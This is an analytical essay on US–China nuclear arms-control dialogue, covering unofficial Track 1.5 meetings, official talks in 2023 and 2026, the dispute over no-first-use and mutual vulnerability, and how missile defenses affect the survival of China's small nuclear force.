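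China was willing to hold official talks on nuclear security, meaning the protection of nuclear materials from theft. The subject offered practical benefits and didn't require China to reveal its arsenal. Chinese participants told the Americans that they needed US help with export controls and the protection of materials, and in 2016 the two governments opened a training center outside Beijing. The governments worked together so actively that the unofficial dialogue dropped nuclear security as a regular subject to avoid interfering. NTI reported that rivalry between the two countries later derailed even this work.

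### How a useful dialogue became an excuse

After years of American requests for official talks, Chinese participants began saying these were unnecessary because the two countries already had a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue. In 2015, some senior participants called the unofficial discussions "richer" and doubted that officials would have time to go into the same depth.

The Americans had to make the unofficial meetings good enough to persuade Beijing that talking about nuclear weapons was worthwhile. But good meetings already gave Beijing much of what it could gain from official talks, including explanations of American policy from people who understood it, without obliging it to disclose anything. Washington therefore decided to give a detailed briefing on the 2010 review only in an official meeting. China declined, presumably because it could learn most of the same things elsewhere.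 The review was public, and the experts discussed it at length in their unofficial meetings.

The United States' remaining leverage was the dialogue itself. From about 2013, the Obama administration hinted that it would not support Track 1.5 forever as a substitute for official talks. US officials later said openly that they might stop paying for the meetings or attending them.

Washington's threat to stop funding the unofficial meetings could work only if China's leaders valued those meetings more than they disliked official ones. There is little sign that they did. The Chinese experts had the most to lose, but the Party leadership had already rejected their apparently unanimous advice to accept official talks. Ending the meetings would also hurt the United States, which had few other ways to meet PLA nuclear officers. Washington repeated the warning for about six years while continuing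 to fund the meetings, and by the time it stopped, the Chinese were hardly using them.

The trap can't be the main reason there were no official talks, because China was already reluctant in 1997, seven years before the Pentagon's dialogue began. China did not agree to official talks when the funding ended either, and the next official round came more than three years later. The comparison is imperfect, because other unofficial channels existed throughout, including a scientists' dialogue that started in 1988.

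Zhang's account makes the American decision to end the unofficial dialogue look stranger. Zhang writes that in 2019 the Trump administration demanded that China join US–Russia disarmament negotiations. China refused but said it was willing to consider a bilateral dialogue on strategic security and arms control, and Washington did not respond positively. If that is right, the United States passed over a possible version of the official talks it had wanted for years, while ending the unofficial dialogue partly because China would not agree to official ones. Neither Roberts nor Santoro and Gromoll mention a Chinese offer when they explain why the funding ended. Being willing to "consider" a dialogue is also a much weaker commitment than proposing a date for one. Washington may have seen the offer as a way to deflect the demand for three-country talks, but it did not test whether China was serious.

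### One round in November 2023

The United States and China held official consultations on arms control and nonproliferation in November 2023, shortly before Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. China had cut off dialogues with Washington when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 halted the first attempt to repair relations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken went to Beijing that June, and other contacts gradually resumed.

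The United States sent officials from the State and Defense departments, while Zhang names only the Foreign Ministry on the Chinese side. The round therefore did not meet Zhang's first condition for a proper nuclear dialogue, which was that both countries send diplomats and defense officials. It lacked China's defense establishment, which the Americans had most wanted to reach.

Zhang nevertheless thought in January 2024 that conditions for an official nuclear dialogue were "now ripening", and proposed other terms. The talks should aim at strategic stability based on acknowledged mutual vulnerability, and cover missile defense, space, cyberspace and military AI as well as nuclear forces. China would join disarmament only after deep American and Russian cuts. Several of these terms would have been hard for Washington to accept. Zhang suggested that experts first resume their own meetings and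 work out the format and content of the official talks.

The experts met again in person in Shanghai in March 2024. In July, China suspended the official consultations. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) attributes the decision to Chinese displeasure over American arms transfers to Taiwan, and describes the November 2023 round as the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control.

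China stopped both the 2008 seminar and the 2023 consultations after a single session because of US arms sales to Taiwan. The unofficial dialogue was more resilient, as the 2010 Hawaii meeting showed. Official talks are probably more fragile because they matter more to Washington, which makes cancelling them an easy way for Beijing to protest.

### Quiet contacts and the Shenzhen declaration

By August 2026, the last US–Russian arms treaty had lapsed, a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty had ended without consensus, and China had carried out another missile test in the Pacific. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

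On September 24, the Wall Street Journal reported that American and Chinese officials had nonetheless been in confidential contact. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), an account of the Journal's story, reports that these contacts took place alongside multilateral meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Journal's opening sentence, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), describes talks about China's "rapidly expanding nuclear arsenal" amid doubts about its compliance with a test ban. Washington wanted China to answer an accusation that it had conducted a very small nuclear explosion, equivalent to ten tons of conventional explosive, in June 2020. Zhang had written in 2024 that China honored its moratorium on testing. The contacts were official and concerned nuclear weapons, but demanding that China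 answer an accusation is very different from discussing strategic stability, as earlier administrations had sought to do.

China and the United States also meet in the "P5 process", an occasional forum for the five states that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Since 2010 their officials have used it to discuss doctrine informally. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that the forum met in New York in the week of October 5 and that no government had publicly described the results. That same week, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the United States was pushing for mutual visits to nuclear sites, though senior Chinese officials denied having proposed any.

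On November 19, Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern the United Nations, petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The fourth is two sentences on nuclear weapons. One reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985 and that the five recognized nuclear powers repeated in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The other commits the three countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

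That second sentence contains the only new commitment. It includes no date, agenda or indication of who will attend. The leaders did not agree to limit or disclose anything, or to hold a separate US–China dialogue, and risk reduction can mean something as modest as a better hotline.

The Russian government lowered expectations the next day. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the summit could become a starting point, but that there were no grounds for expecting negotiations soon, let alone for discussing their format, according to *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He would not predict a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. *Рябков* (2026), from the Moscow business newspaper Коммерсантъ, adds that he thought it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapon are appearing.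 This suggests that the governments would argue about the agenda before any meeting.

China's position may have softened slightly. Xi's published remarks called for the eventual elimination of all nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders usually do, but the Arms Control Association points out that he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins arms control. However, Trump's comments to Fox News that same morning make the omission weaker evidence of a change. He said that China, when asked to stop building, asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and he called such a cut "a hard thing" to do. If Trump reported the exchange accurately, China still expects large American reductions in return for restraint.

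### Whether the experts brought any of this about

The timing of the official contacts follows the wider relationship much more closely than it follows the experts' work. China did not accept a bilateral nuclear dialogue during the years that Yao calls the unofficial series' "golden times". It accepted a round in 2023, more than three years after that series ended, because the two governments were repairing relations before a summit. In an introduction to a Chinese article that csloh (2024) reposted in summary, Jingdong Yuan of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI similarly attributes the interruptions largely to what China sees as American disregard for its basic interests, above all over Taiwan.

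The 2026 declaration is a harder case because unofficial talks came just before it. On November 9 and 10, NTI held its Beijing talks on accidental and unauthorized nuclear use. They were about "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country checks its own nuclear systems for weaknesses. It was the third meeting of its kind, and Zhang's institution, Grandview, was a partner. Ten days later, the presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

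The overlap in subject suggests a link, but "reducing nuclear risks" is a common phrase that the leaders could have used without borrowing it. NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, did not claim to be shaping the summit. She said that fail-safe talks could be a starting point as Trump and Xi worked to improve relations. In her account, the leaders' rapprochement gave the experts an opening. Trump also had his own reasons to want nuclear talks, including the growth of China's arsenal. That growth may also have weakened China's old objection that the two forces were too unequal for talks to make sense, although no Chinese official has given this as a reason.

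The experts may still have contributed in ways the dates don't show. Zhang credits the unofficial talks with producing "important common understandings" about how an official dialogue might work. By the end of the old series, participants had agreed that an official dialogue should cover space, cyberspace and conventional weapons as well as nuclear forces, to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. They had also spent years learning which questions would end a conversation. This work could save officials a lot of time once their leaders have told them to talk. The clearest evidence of such a contribution would be an official agenda that resembled the experts' proposals, but the Shenzhen declaration doesn't include an agenda.

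## No-first-use and mutual vulnerability as China's opening demands

In the unofficial meetings, Chinese delegations repeatedly asked the United States to adopt a no-first-use pledge and to accept publicly that the two countries are mutually vulnerable. Santoro and Gromoll recall that in almost every session the Chinese looked for some sign that Washington was not seeking "absolute security", meaning safety from Chinese retaliation. *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (Santoro, 2022) reports that Chinese strategists described the lack of a US acknowledgement of vulnerability as the main obstacle to official talks and to more openness about China's arsenal.

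### A force built to absorb the first blow

Chinese participants traced the no-first-use policy to Mao Zedong's time, when the PLA developed a doctrine of absorbing a nuclear attack and then counterattacking. Mao wanted nuclear weapons "to smash nuclear bullying". The Chinese experts told Roberts and the other Americans that this was better described as counter-deterrence than as deterrence. If China can hit back, a threat to attack it with nuclear weapons is not believable and cannot coerce it.

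According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report to the treaty's other members, China keeps its nuclear force at a "moderate" level of alert in normal times. If another country threatened China with nuclear weapons, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, would raise the alert level. China would launch a counterstrike only after a nuclear attack. The ministry says its no-first-use pledge holds "at any time and under any circumstances", and that China is the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers to have made it.

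Roberts notes that for decades China built a force consistent with its no-first-use pledge. That is good evidence that the pledge described real plans, but the evidence weakens as the force grows and becomes more capable.

The Chinese delegations were fairly relaxed about the huge American lead in warheads, because they thought Washington believed that China would retaliate, even if not promptly. The PLA's official dictionary defines parity as a condition of mutual vulnerability, regardless of the numbers. The delegations worried instead about the combination of conventional missiles and missile defenses.

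### What the requests would have committed Washington to

Santoro and Gromoll suspect that China asked for a no-first-use pledge mainly to free itself from the fear of American nuclear weapons in a conventional war over Taiwan, against Japan or on the Korean Peninsula. The pledge would not by itself have required the United States to give up any weapons.

Accepting mutual vulnerability would have had almost the opposite effect. The United States could still have threatened to use nuclear weapons first on behalf of an ally, but it would have given up trying to escape retaliation. In practice, Santoro and Gromoll write, it would have had to limit its missile defenses and some other capabilities. Surprisingly, the two sides never discussed which capabilities or by how much, although China pressed the demand for 15 years.

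### The American case against a pledge

American delegations gave several reasons for refusing no-first-use. They regarded the pledge as an unverifiable political statement that need not affect how a country builds or plans to use its forces. They also said it would shake the confidence of Japan and South Korea, which might then build their own nuclear weapons. And they said the United States would very probably try other means before using nuclear weapons.

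The objection about verification is only partly convincing. Nobody can inspect an intention, but a country's forces can make a pledge more or less believable, as China's own small arsenal did. The American delegates called no-first-use a good, stabilizing policy for China. Santoro and Gromoll go further and call the Chinese reasoning muddled. If China trusted an American pledge, they argue, it would not need a retaliatory force, and if it didn't, the pledge would be worthless. But countries often want both a promise and protection in case it is broken. A pledge can also influence which weapons a military buys and what it trains for. Santoro and Gromoll argue more convincingly that an American pledge would carry little weight unless the United States also gave up the ability to strike first, which it could hardly do without Russia.

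The objection about allies is much stronger, partly because the Chinese had conceded its premise. In the early meetings some of them reluctantly admitted that the American nuclear umbrella kept Japan and South Korea from going nuclear. They later grew more hostile to the umbrella, and in 2015 they complained that it "molests" Chinese interests. But Beijing still worries about a nuclear-armed Japan. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, warned a United Nations committee about a country that was accumulating plutonium and openly discussing nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) makes clear that he meant Japan. In the same speech he asked the nuclear powers for a treaty on mutual no-first-use, which would remove part of Japan's reason for not building nuclear weapons.

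The Americans explained that declining to pledge no first use did not mean they had a first-use policy, but even this explanation was not conveyed accurately. Yao, a retired PLA general who took part in the dialogue, lists it among the points on which the two sides had reached an understanding, and adds that the United States would use nuclear weapons "only as a last resort". Santoro and Gromoll recall the Americans saying explicitly that theirs was *not* a last-resort policy. Such a policy would promise China considerably more, and if Yao came away believing the United States had one, China's leaders may have heard the same.

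### A fact that no president could say aloud

Some very senior American delegates readily conceded that mutual vulnerability with China was already an "objective fact". A State Department advisory board wrote in 2012 that it should be considered "a fact of life". But the delegates explained that no president could announce this to the public, Congress and allies such as Japan. The United States could go no further than "strategic stability with China", the goal in the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review.

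Another reason, Roberts recalls, was that some US policymakers feared Communist Party leaders, unlike Chinese military experts, would see the statement as appeasement. Those leaders might then act aggressively in a crisis, expecting the United States to hold back.

The Chinese were somewhat satisfied with the term "strategic stability", which they could read as a tacit admission of mutual vulnerability, and they came to see American silence as better than an explicit attempt to escape vulnerability. But they kept asking Washington to acknowledge it. Chinese analysts argued that Washington's assurances about missile defense were inconsistent with its refusal to accept vulnerability. The criticism is fair, because if the United States really had no intention of neutralizing China's deterrent, accepting vulnerability would have added very little to what it was already promising.

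The fear of emboldening Beijing is harder to assess. China's leaders know what their missiles can do, so they would learn nothing about the military balance from an American statement. But they might infer something about American resolve, and Japan would be listening too. American experts who agree on the facts still disagree about whether to make such a statement. In Santoro's edited volume, Roberts argues that vulnerability is inescapable and that the United States should acknowledge it, partly because this would help it and its allies compete with China. Matthew Costlow replies in another chapter that the drawbacks far outweigh the benefits.

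*Why Is China Building Up Its Nuclear Arsenal?*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, proposed a middle course. The United States would discuss mutual vulnerability first and formally accept it only in return for clarifications and commitments. China would have to explain, for example, which American actions it regarded as threats to its core interests and which as ordinary political disagreements, such as criticism of its human rights record. This would have tested how much Beijing wanted the acknowledgement. In the unofficial dialogue, the Americans instead explained why they could not give it, and the Chinese repeated the request at the next meeting.

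### Doubts inside China

In 2008, Chinese participants argued about no-first-use in front of the Americans and disclosed that a high-level review in Beijing had considered whether to keep the policy, abandon it or attach conditions. The review took place because American military developments were putting pressure on China's small force. According to Roberts, the participants said Party leaders had kept the policy and decided to address any credibility problems by improving the quality of China's forces first. A large increase in numbers would have contradicted the message that China was rising peacefully.

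The hardest case for China's no-first-use pledge was a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Because the pledge applies under any circumstances, it would require China to wait even if American non-nuclear missiles were destroying its nuclear launchers one by one, perhaps until it had nothing left to retaliate with. Some Chinese participants said that no-first-use could not survive in those circumstances. Chinese strategists also warned that China would have to retaliate "with all it had" if the United States attacked its strategic forces and command centers, even with conventional weapons, a warning that is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

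Some Chinese participants asked whether a promise not to use nuclear weapons first against other countries would cover Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China. Santoro and Gromoll call the question "bizarre but appropriate" and do not report an answer.

Yao writes that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use pledge was authentic, although they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Santoro and Gromoll write more bluntly that few expected it to hold in a major crisis. The two accounts are compatible, but agreement that the pledge is authentic is not very reassuring, because China is only likely to consider using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances.

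Doubts have surfaced several times since. In 2021 a former Chinese disarmament ambassador suggested rethinking the policy because of the American military presence in the region, but the government reaffirmed it, as Liu reported in *China backs 'no first use' nuclear policy*. Later, *China's No First Use of Nuclear Weapons Policy*, from the London defense institute RUSI, pointed out that a Chinese plan for reforming global governance left out the pledge. The omission did not signal a change, as Chinese officials have repeated the pledge many times since then.

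In October 2022 the Carnegie Endowment's *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* included a suggestion that Americans ask why Beijing had been silent about Vladimir Putin's threats during the Ukraine war to use nuclear weapons first. One possible answer was that China had never taken no-first-use seriously. The following month Xi told the German chancellor that countries should jointly oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. He did not name Russia, according to the account from China's Foreign Ministry.

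### Two meanings of strategic stability

Washington offered "strategic stability" as a substitute for accepting vulnerability. The Americans used the phrase only about nuclear weapons, but many Chinese participants applied it to the whole relationship, including the global distribution of power. The Chinese therefore wondered whether American calls for stability were meant to preserve the status quo and hold back China's rise.

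The Chinese alternative was stability built on cooperation and "mutual respect". After the 2013 Sunnylands summit, the Americans asked what this involved and concluded that it meant accepting a Chinese sphere of influence in Asia. So the dispute was only partly about vocabulary. A better translation would have removed some confusion, but also made the disagreement over Asia easier to see.

In the later years of the dialogue, the Chinese became more receptive to the narrower American meaning of strategic stability, just as the Trump administration was dropping the term. At the 2020 workshop, experts from both countries still saw the concept as a useful organizing idea, and the Chinese wanted to call it "asymmetric" to reflect the difference in forces.

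The broad meaning also has merit. The war that both sides fear would probably begin with conventional fighting over Taiwan, which a definition limited to nuclear weapons leaves out. The definition the Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2022 was accordingly much closer to the Chinese one. Under it, the United States would not try to overthrow the Chinese government or encourage Taiwanese independence, and China would not change the status quo in Taiwan or elsewhere by force. But if a nuclear dialogue has to settle Taiwan first, it may never get to nuclear weapons.

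### Li Bin's proposed exchange

Li Bin, the physicist who had written about the two countries' nuclear glossary, proposed a way to avoid these arguments in the volume that Roberts edited in 2020. He used the narrow, American definition of strategic stability. The United States would assure China that it did not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would assure the United States that it did not intend to seek numerical parity. Li Bin called this arrangement "asymmetrical strategic stability" and wanted it to replace transparency as the objective of nuclear dialogue.

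In the earlier example of country A with 1,000 warheads and country B with 100, A would promise not to pursue the ability to stop the ten warheads that survive A's attack, so B would keep its deterrent. B would promise not to build up to 1,000, which would preserve A's lead.

The proposal has advantages over the older Chinese demands. It asks for neither a no-first-use pledge nor the politically damaging words "mutual vulnerability", so an American president could accept it without changing US promises to Japan and South Korea. It also gives Washington something in return. China had usually asked for a pledge without making a specific offer, suggesting only that trust would make other things possible.

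The weakness of Li Bin's proposed exchange is that both governments, or people close to them, had already given these assurances separately. US policy documents stated that missile defenses were not meant to undermine stability with China, and Chinese participants said repeatedly that their country would not seek parity, but neither side was reassured. Repeating the assurances together would help only if each side could check some of what the other said, and the Chinese assurance would be very hard to check without knowing how many warheads China had. The exchange would therefore need a fair amount of transparency, though Li Bin was right that transparency is a tool and not an end in itself. The growth of China's arsenal since 2020 has made a promise not to seek parity more valuable to Washington but harder to believe.

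### The demands in 2026

In January 1994 China gave the other four recognized nuclear states a draft no-first-use treaty, and later that year it exchanged no-first-use pledges with Russia. In July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry circulated draft elements for a new agreement among the five, and said they could issue a political statement instead of concluding a treaty. A statement would be much easier for a US government to adopt because it would not need the Senate's approval, though the problem with allies would remain.

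By 2026 Chinese diplomats were regularly calling for a no-first-use treaty. At a review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty on May 1, the Chinese Delegation (2026) called for negotiations to begin as soon as possible. Li Chijiang repeated the call at the United Nations on October 16, according to Xinhua. Replying to criticism the same day, he said that China's policy had not changed and would not change. In Xinhua's account, he also argued that openness about intentions matters most in current conditions, so China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is the most meaningful transparency measure. This argument allows China to answer questions about the size of its arsenal by restating that promise.

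American policy has not moved toward either Chinese request. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) writes that the United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances that threaten its own or its allies' vital interests. Washington also defends "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. Accepting mutual vulnerability would mean giving up much of that aim. According to Zhao, American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war, despite its no-first-use pledge. Chinese analysts consider a nuclear strategy aggressive if it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats or aims to win a nuclear war, and they think American strategy does both.

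### Precondition, bargaining position or excuse

China held official nuclear talks in 2008 and 2023, and agreed to more at Shenzhen in 2026, although Washington had met neither of its demands. Chinese experts had also advised their leaders to accept the Obama administration's invitation while both demands were unmet. So the demands were not a true precondition for talks, even if Chinese strategists told their American counterparts they were.

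China's demands were more than an excuse. China had promoted no-first-use for a decade before the dialogue began and had built its forces to match. A country with a small arsenal has good reason to want to know whether a much stronger one is trying to disarm it. From the early 2010s the Chinese delegations grew more confident that their forces would survive an attack, yet they kept asking the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability. This suggests they wanted military security as well as a statement of American intentions, including respect for China's status.

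Both requests were probably sincere bargaining positions, but China also benefited if the United States refused them. The vulnerability request was closer to something Washington could have granted. No-first-use also served China's interest in weakening American alliances, and Beijing could be confident that Washington would refuse it. As long as Washington did, China could blame the United States for the absence of official talks and avoid questions about its own arsenal.

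Washington never made a concrete offer to acknowledge mutual vulnerability in exchange for regular official talks and some information about China's forces. Such an offer would have shown how much Beijing wanted the acknowledgement and whether it would give anything in return. The Chinese strategists had said that acknowledgement would lead to both talks and greater openness. China has since agreed to talks without it, but whether it would have disclosed more about its arsenal remains unknown.

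## Missile defense and the survival of a small nuclear force

In the volume Roberts edited, Yao lists US missile defenses first among the concerns that China raised. The United States would have had to limit these defenses under mutual vulnerability. On a simple count, the worry looks exaggerated. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, put the system that protects US territory at 44 to 64 interceptors and assume the United States would fire four at each incoming warhead. At that rate, 64 interceptors could engage only 16 of China's hundreds of warheads.

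Li Bin and Wu Riqiang, both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that this comparison should count only the warheads that would survive a first strike, as with country B in the earlier example.

### A worked example

This example uses countries A and B again, with different arsenals. The rates below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for real weapons.

B has 40 warheads that can reach A. A's first strike destroys 90 percent of them, leaving four. B fires all four, and A launches four interceptors at each. Each interceptor succeeds half the time, independently of the others.

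A warhead gets through only if all four interceptors miss it, which has a probability of 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. A therefore has about a 94 percent chance of stopping any given warhead and about a 77 percent chance (0.9375^4) of stopping all four. That leaves about a 23 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through, whereas all four would have arrived without a defense.

If B now has 600 warheads and A has 44 interceptors, the same losses leave B with 60 warheads. At four interceptors per warhead, A can engage only 11 of them. The other 49 face no defense, and about 50 land in total. A could do better by firing one interceptor at each of 44 warheads, but about 38 would still land.

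The defense might therefore change a decision in the first case but hardly matters in the second. A leader who would never accept the certain loss of four cities might accept a 23 percent risk of losing one, especially if war already seemed unavoidable. Together, a first strike and a defense thus give A a damage-limitation capability. Glaser and Fetter (2016) described the question of whether to keep such a capability against China as central to US nuclear strategy, and found that it had attracted little public attention.

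The 23 percent figure is very sensitive to the assumptions behind it.

| Change to the 40-warhead example | Chance that at least one warhead gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Eight warheads survive instead of four | 40% |
| A fires 44 interceptors, 11 at each warhead | 0.2% |
| Each warhead travels with nine perfect decoys, and A fires one interceptor at each object | 94% |
| A's interceptors either all hit or all miss | 50% |

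Decoys help B the most. A missile can release light balloons along with its warhead, and if A's sensors cannot tell the balloons from the warhead, A has to shoot at all of them. The last row shows the effect of correlated failures, where all the interceptors fail together because a radar misreads the targets or they share a software fault. Each interceptor still succeeds half the time on average, but B's chance of getting a warhead through more than doubles.

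The example also leaves out B's own failures, such as missiles that do not work or a launch order that never arrives. It treats every warhead as able to reach A, but the estimate of about 620 Chinese warheads includes warheads for shorter-range missiles. Most important, the 10 percent survival rate is a guess, and neither A nor B could be sure of the real rate before a war.

### Wu Riqiang's model

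Wu spent six years as a missile engineer at a Chinese state aerospace company before becoming an academic. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified nuclear exchange model to estimate how well China's actual forces could have retaliated after a nuclear attack by the Soviet Union in 1984, or by the United States in 2000 or 2010. In the model, China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured", and Wu concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence must be very low.

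An earlier article, Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, explains why. Wu lists four ways to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack:

- build so many weapons that some must survive;
- keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times;
- keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning of an attack;
- keep mobile missiles moving at random.

In Wu's account, China's mobile missiles did not meet the last condition. They stayed in garrisons or underground except during a crisis or training. A launch unit for the DF-21, a medium-range missile, traveled with six support vehicles, which made it easier to spot, and it could fire only from sites the PLA had already surveyed. An attacker could also trap the missiles underground by sealing the tunnel entrances.

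China instead had "first strike uncertainty", meaning an attacker could not be confident of destroying its whole force. This uncertainty came mainly from concealment. Wu's favorite precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and there was no evidence that it had destroyed any mobile launchers. Chinese leaders seem to have found this doubt sufficient. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons program, wanted only a "rudimentary" means of striking back.

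Wu then asks how much uncertainty is enough. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, once said that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. Healey meant America's willingness to retaliate, so the figure does not transfer directly to warheads and interceptors, but it is a rough yardstick for what was at stake for China. In the worked example, B's 23 percent chance is well above Healey's 5 percent, but it would fall far below that if A fired all 44 interceptors. A country that relies on its enemy's doubts has reason to fear even a defense that works less well than the enemy's leaders believe, because their confidence in it might remove those doubts.

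Wu's results also weaken the more alarming Chinese claims. If China's leaders felt reasonably safe in 2000 and 2010 even though retaliation was far from assured, deterrence could survive much American technical progress. In *Merits of Uncertainty*, a talk at an American weapons laboratory, Wu (2019) attributed China's low standard to its faith in the taboo against using nuclear weapons and to a preference for political control over survivability. Wu also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's wealth and technical ability. The model's latest case is 2010, before most of the recent growth in China's arsenal, so it cannot show how safe the force is now.

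### Finding the missiles before they launch

Interceptors matter only after a first strike has destroyed most of the other side's nuclear weapons, which requires finding them. Li and Wu think the US ability to limit damage depends more on intelligence than on the number of American warheads. They point to two long-running American efforts besides missile defense.

Anti-submarine warfare is one threat to the survival of China's small nuclear force. A 2009 US Navy chart showed China's newer missile submarine, the Type 094, as noisier than a Cold War Soviet missile submarine. The Type 094's JL-2 missile, with a reported range of 7,200 kilometers, could not reach the continental United States from the Chinese coast. To get within range, the submarine had to pass through straits between islands held by the United States and its allies, where seabed sensors could detect it. China has been developing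 quieter submarines and longer-range missiles, which reduce this problem.

The other effort is to track missile trucks with radar satellites that detect moving vehicles. These satellites could in principle follow the mobile missiles that China built because they were hard to find. Li and Wu note that this competition is very different from the Soviet–American one, in which both sides built much the same weapons. Comparing how many of each weapon the two sides have would not show that one side's satellites can cancel the advantage of the other's mobile missiles.

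Chinese academics raised the same issue in person at the small Beijing meeting in autumn 2019. Santoro and Gromoll heard several of them complain, in what seemed a coordinated way, about American reconnaissance along China's coast, where the PLA kept strategic weapons. They said this reconnaissance could lead China to adjust the size of its force.

### Ships, radars and two briefings

Chinese participants made their most technical arguments about missile defenses in Asia. In 2011 they presented formal papers concluding that American and Japanese ship-based interceptors could, in certain circumstances, threaten China's deterrent as much as the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California. American experts considered those circumstances extremely unlikely. The Chinese were especially worried about the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-based interceptor that they thought could intercept intercontinental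 and even submarine-launched missiles.

The Chinese were at least partly right about the interceptor's capability. In November 2020 the US Missile Defense Agency announced that a Navy destroyer had used one to destroy a target representing an intercontinental missile. Hitting one target in a planned test is far easier than stopping a real attack with decoys.

The sharpest dispute was over Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American system that shoots down shorter-range missiles. In 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy it in South Korea to defend against North Korean attack. The Chinese objected less to its interceptors than to its powerful radar, which they feared would give the United States earlier warning of a launch of China's mobile missiles.

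Li and Wu add a subtler objection about decoys. A radar in Alaska or California sees approaching warheads from the front, so decoys have to resemble them only from that side. A radar in South Korea would see Chinese warheads from behind as they flew toward the United States, and might be able to distinguish them from decoys if their backs differed. This is a serious argument, because decoys helped the attacker more than any other change in the worked example. But Li and Wu concede that China could make the backs match too, at some extra cost. The radar's data would also have to reach the homeland defense in time to be useful. THAAD in South Korea could therefore make retaliation more expensive to guarantee, but this is a much weaker objection than the claim that it could prevent retaliation.

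The US government offered China an official technical briefing on THAAD, and China declined. When the unofficial dialogue included a briefing on the same subject, the Chinese participants asked whether operators could quickly reorient the radar when it was watching for distant launches instead of guiding interceptors. They also asked how many THAAD batteries it would take to defend South Korea and how these would work with the South Korean military's own defenses. The questions were so specific that Santoro and Gromoll thought the Chinese had analyzed the system in depth beforehand.

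China evidently wanted the information but not the official meeting. Santoro and Gromoll do not explain the refusal. One likely reason is that Beijing was punishing South Korea over the deployment, and accepting an official American explanation would have made its objections harder to maintain. An expert attending in a private capacity could listen without conceding anything. The unofficial briefing therefore conveyed an explanation that the official channel could not, though it changed few minds. In 2017 the two sides still disagreed deeply about whether American defenses endangered China's deterrent.

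### Why the American assurances failed

Americans could repeat Washington's written assurances about stability with China. They could also point out, correctly, that the homeland system was far too small to stop a large attack, with 44 interceptors against 600 warheads.

Under its no-first-use policy, China would fire nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, so it could launch a large strike only if the United States had not already destroyed most of its force. The Chinese were thinking about a small, disorganized retaliation with whatever was left. A defense built to stop a handful of North Korean missiles is about the right size to stop a handful of surviving Chinese ones, so when Americans argued convincingly that their system could handle North Korea, they gave China more reason to worry.

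The homeland system tries to hit warheads in space, midway through their flight, and North Korea borders China, so interceptors placed to meet missiles from one country can also meet missiles from the other. Some American scientists had proposed intercepting North Korean missiles soon after launch, while their engines were still burning. Such a system would have been little use against a country as large as China, and Li and Wu fault Washington for rejecting it. In their view, American officials tend to say that the defense is not aimed at China because they cannot say that its design would be ineffective against China. That is a fair criticism of the assurance, but it doesn't prove that the United States chose the design with China in mind. Intercepting a missile soon after launch is very hard, because its engines burn for only a few minutes.

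The Chinese also did not believe that current US intentions would last. The United States had signed the ABM Treaty and then left it in 2002. Chinese military leaders reportedly judged capabilities rather than intentions, because intentions could change quickly, and PLA participants told the Americans, "We are not idiots". Wu (2015) acknowledges the argument that the existing defense was not very effective because it struggled to distinguish warheads from decoys, but says that China worried about an unpredictable future. Technical briefings on the current system could not settle that worry.

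### The American case

North Korea's missiles were a real and growing danger, and the United States could hardly leave its territory, troops and allies undefended because China objected. American participants warned repeatedly that North Korean tests would lead to more of the defenses China disliked, and said it was in China's own interest to press Pyongyang to stop. By 2017 the threat had grown much as they had warned.

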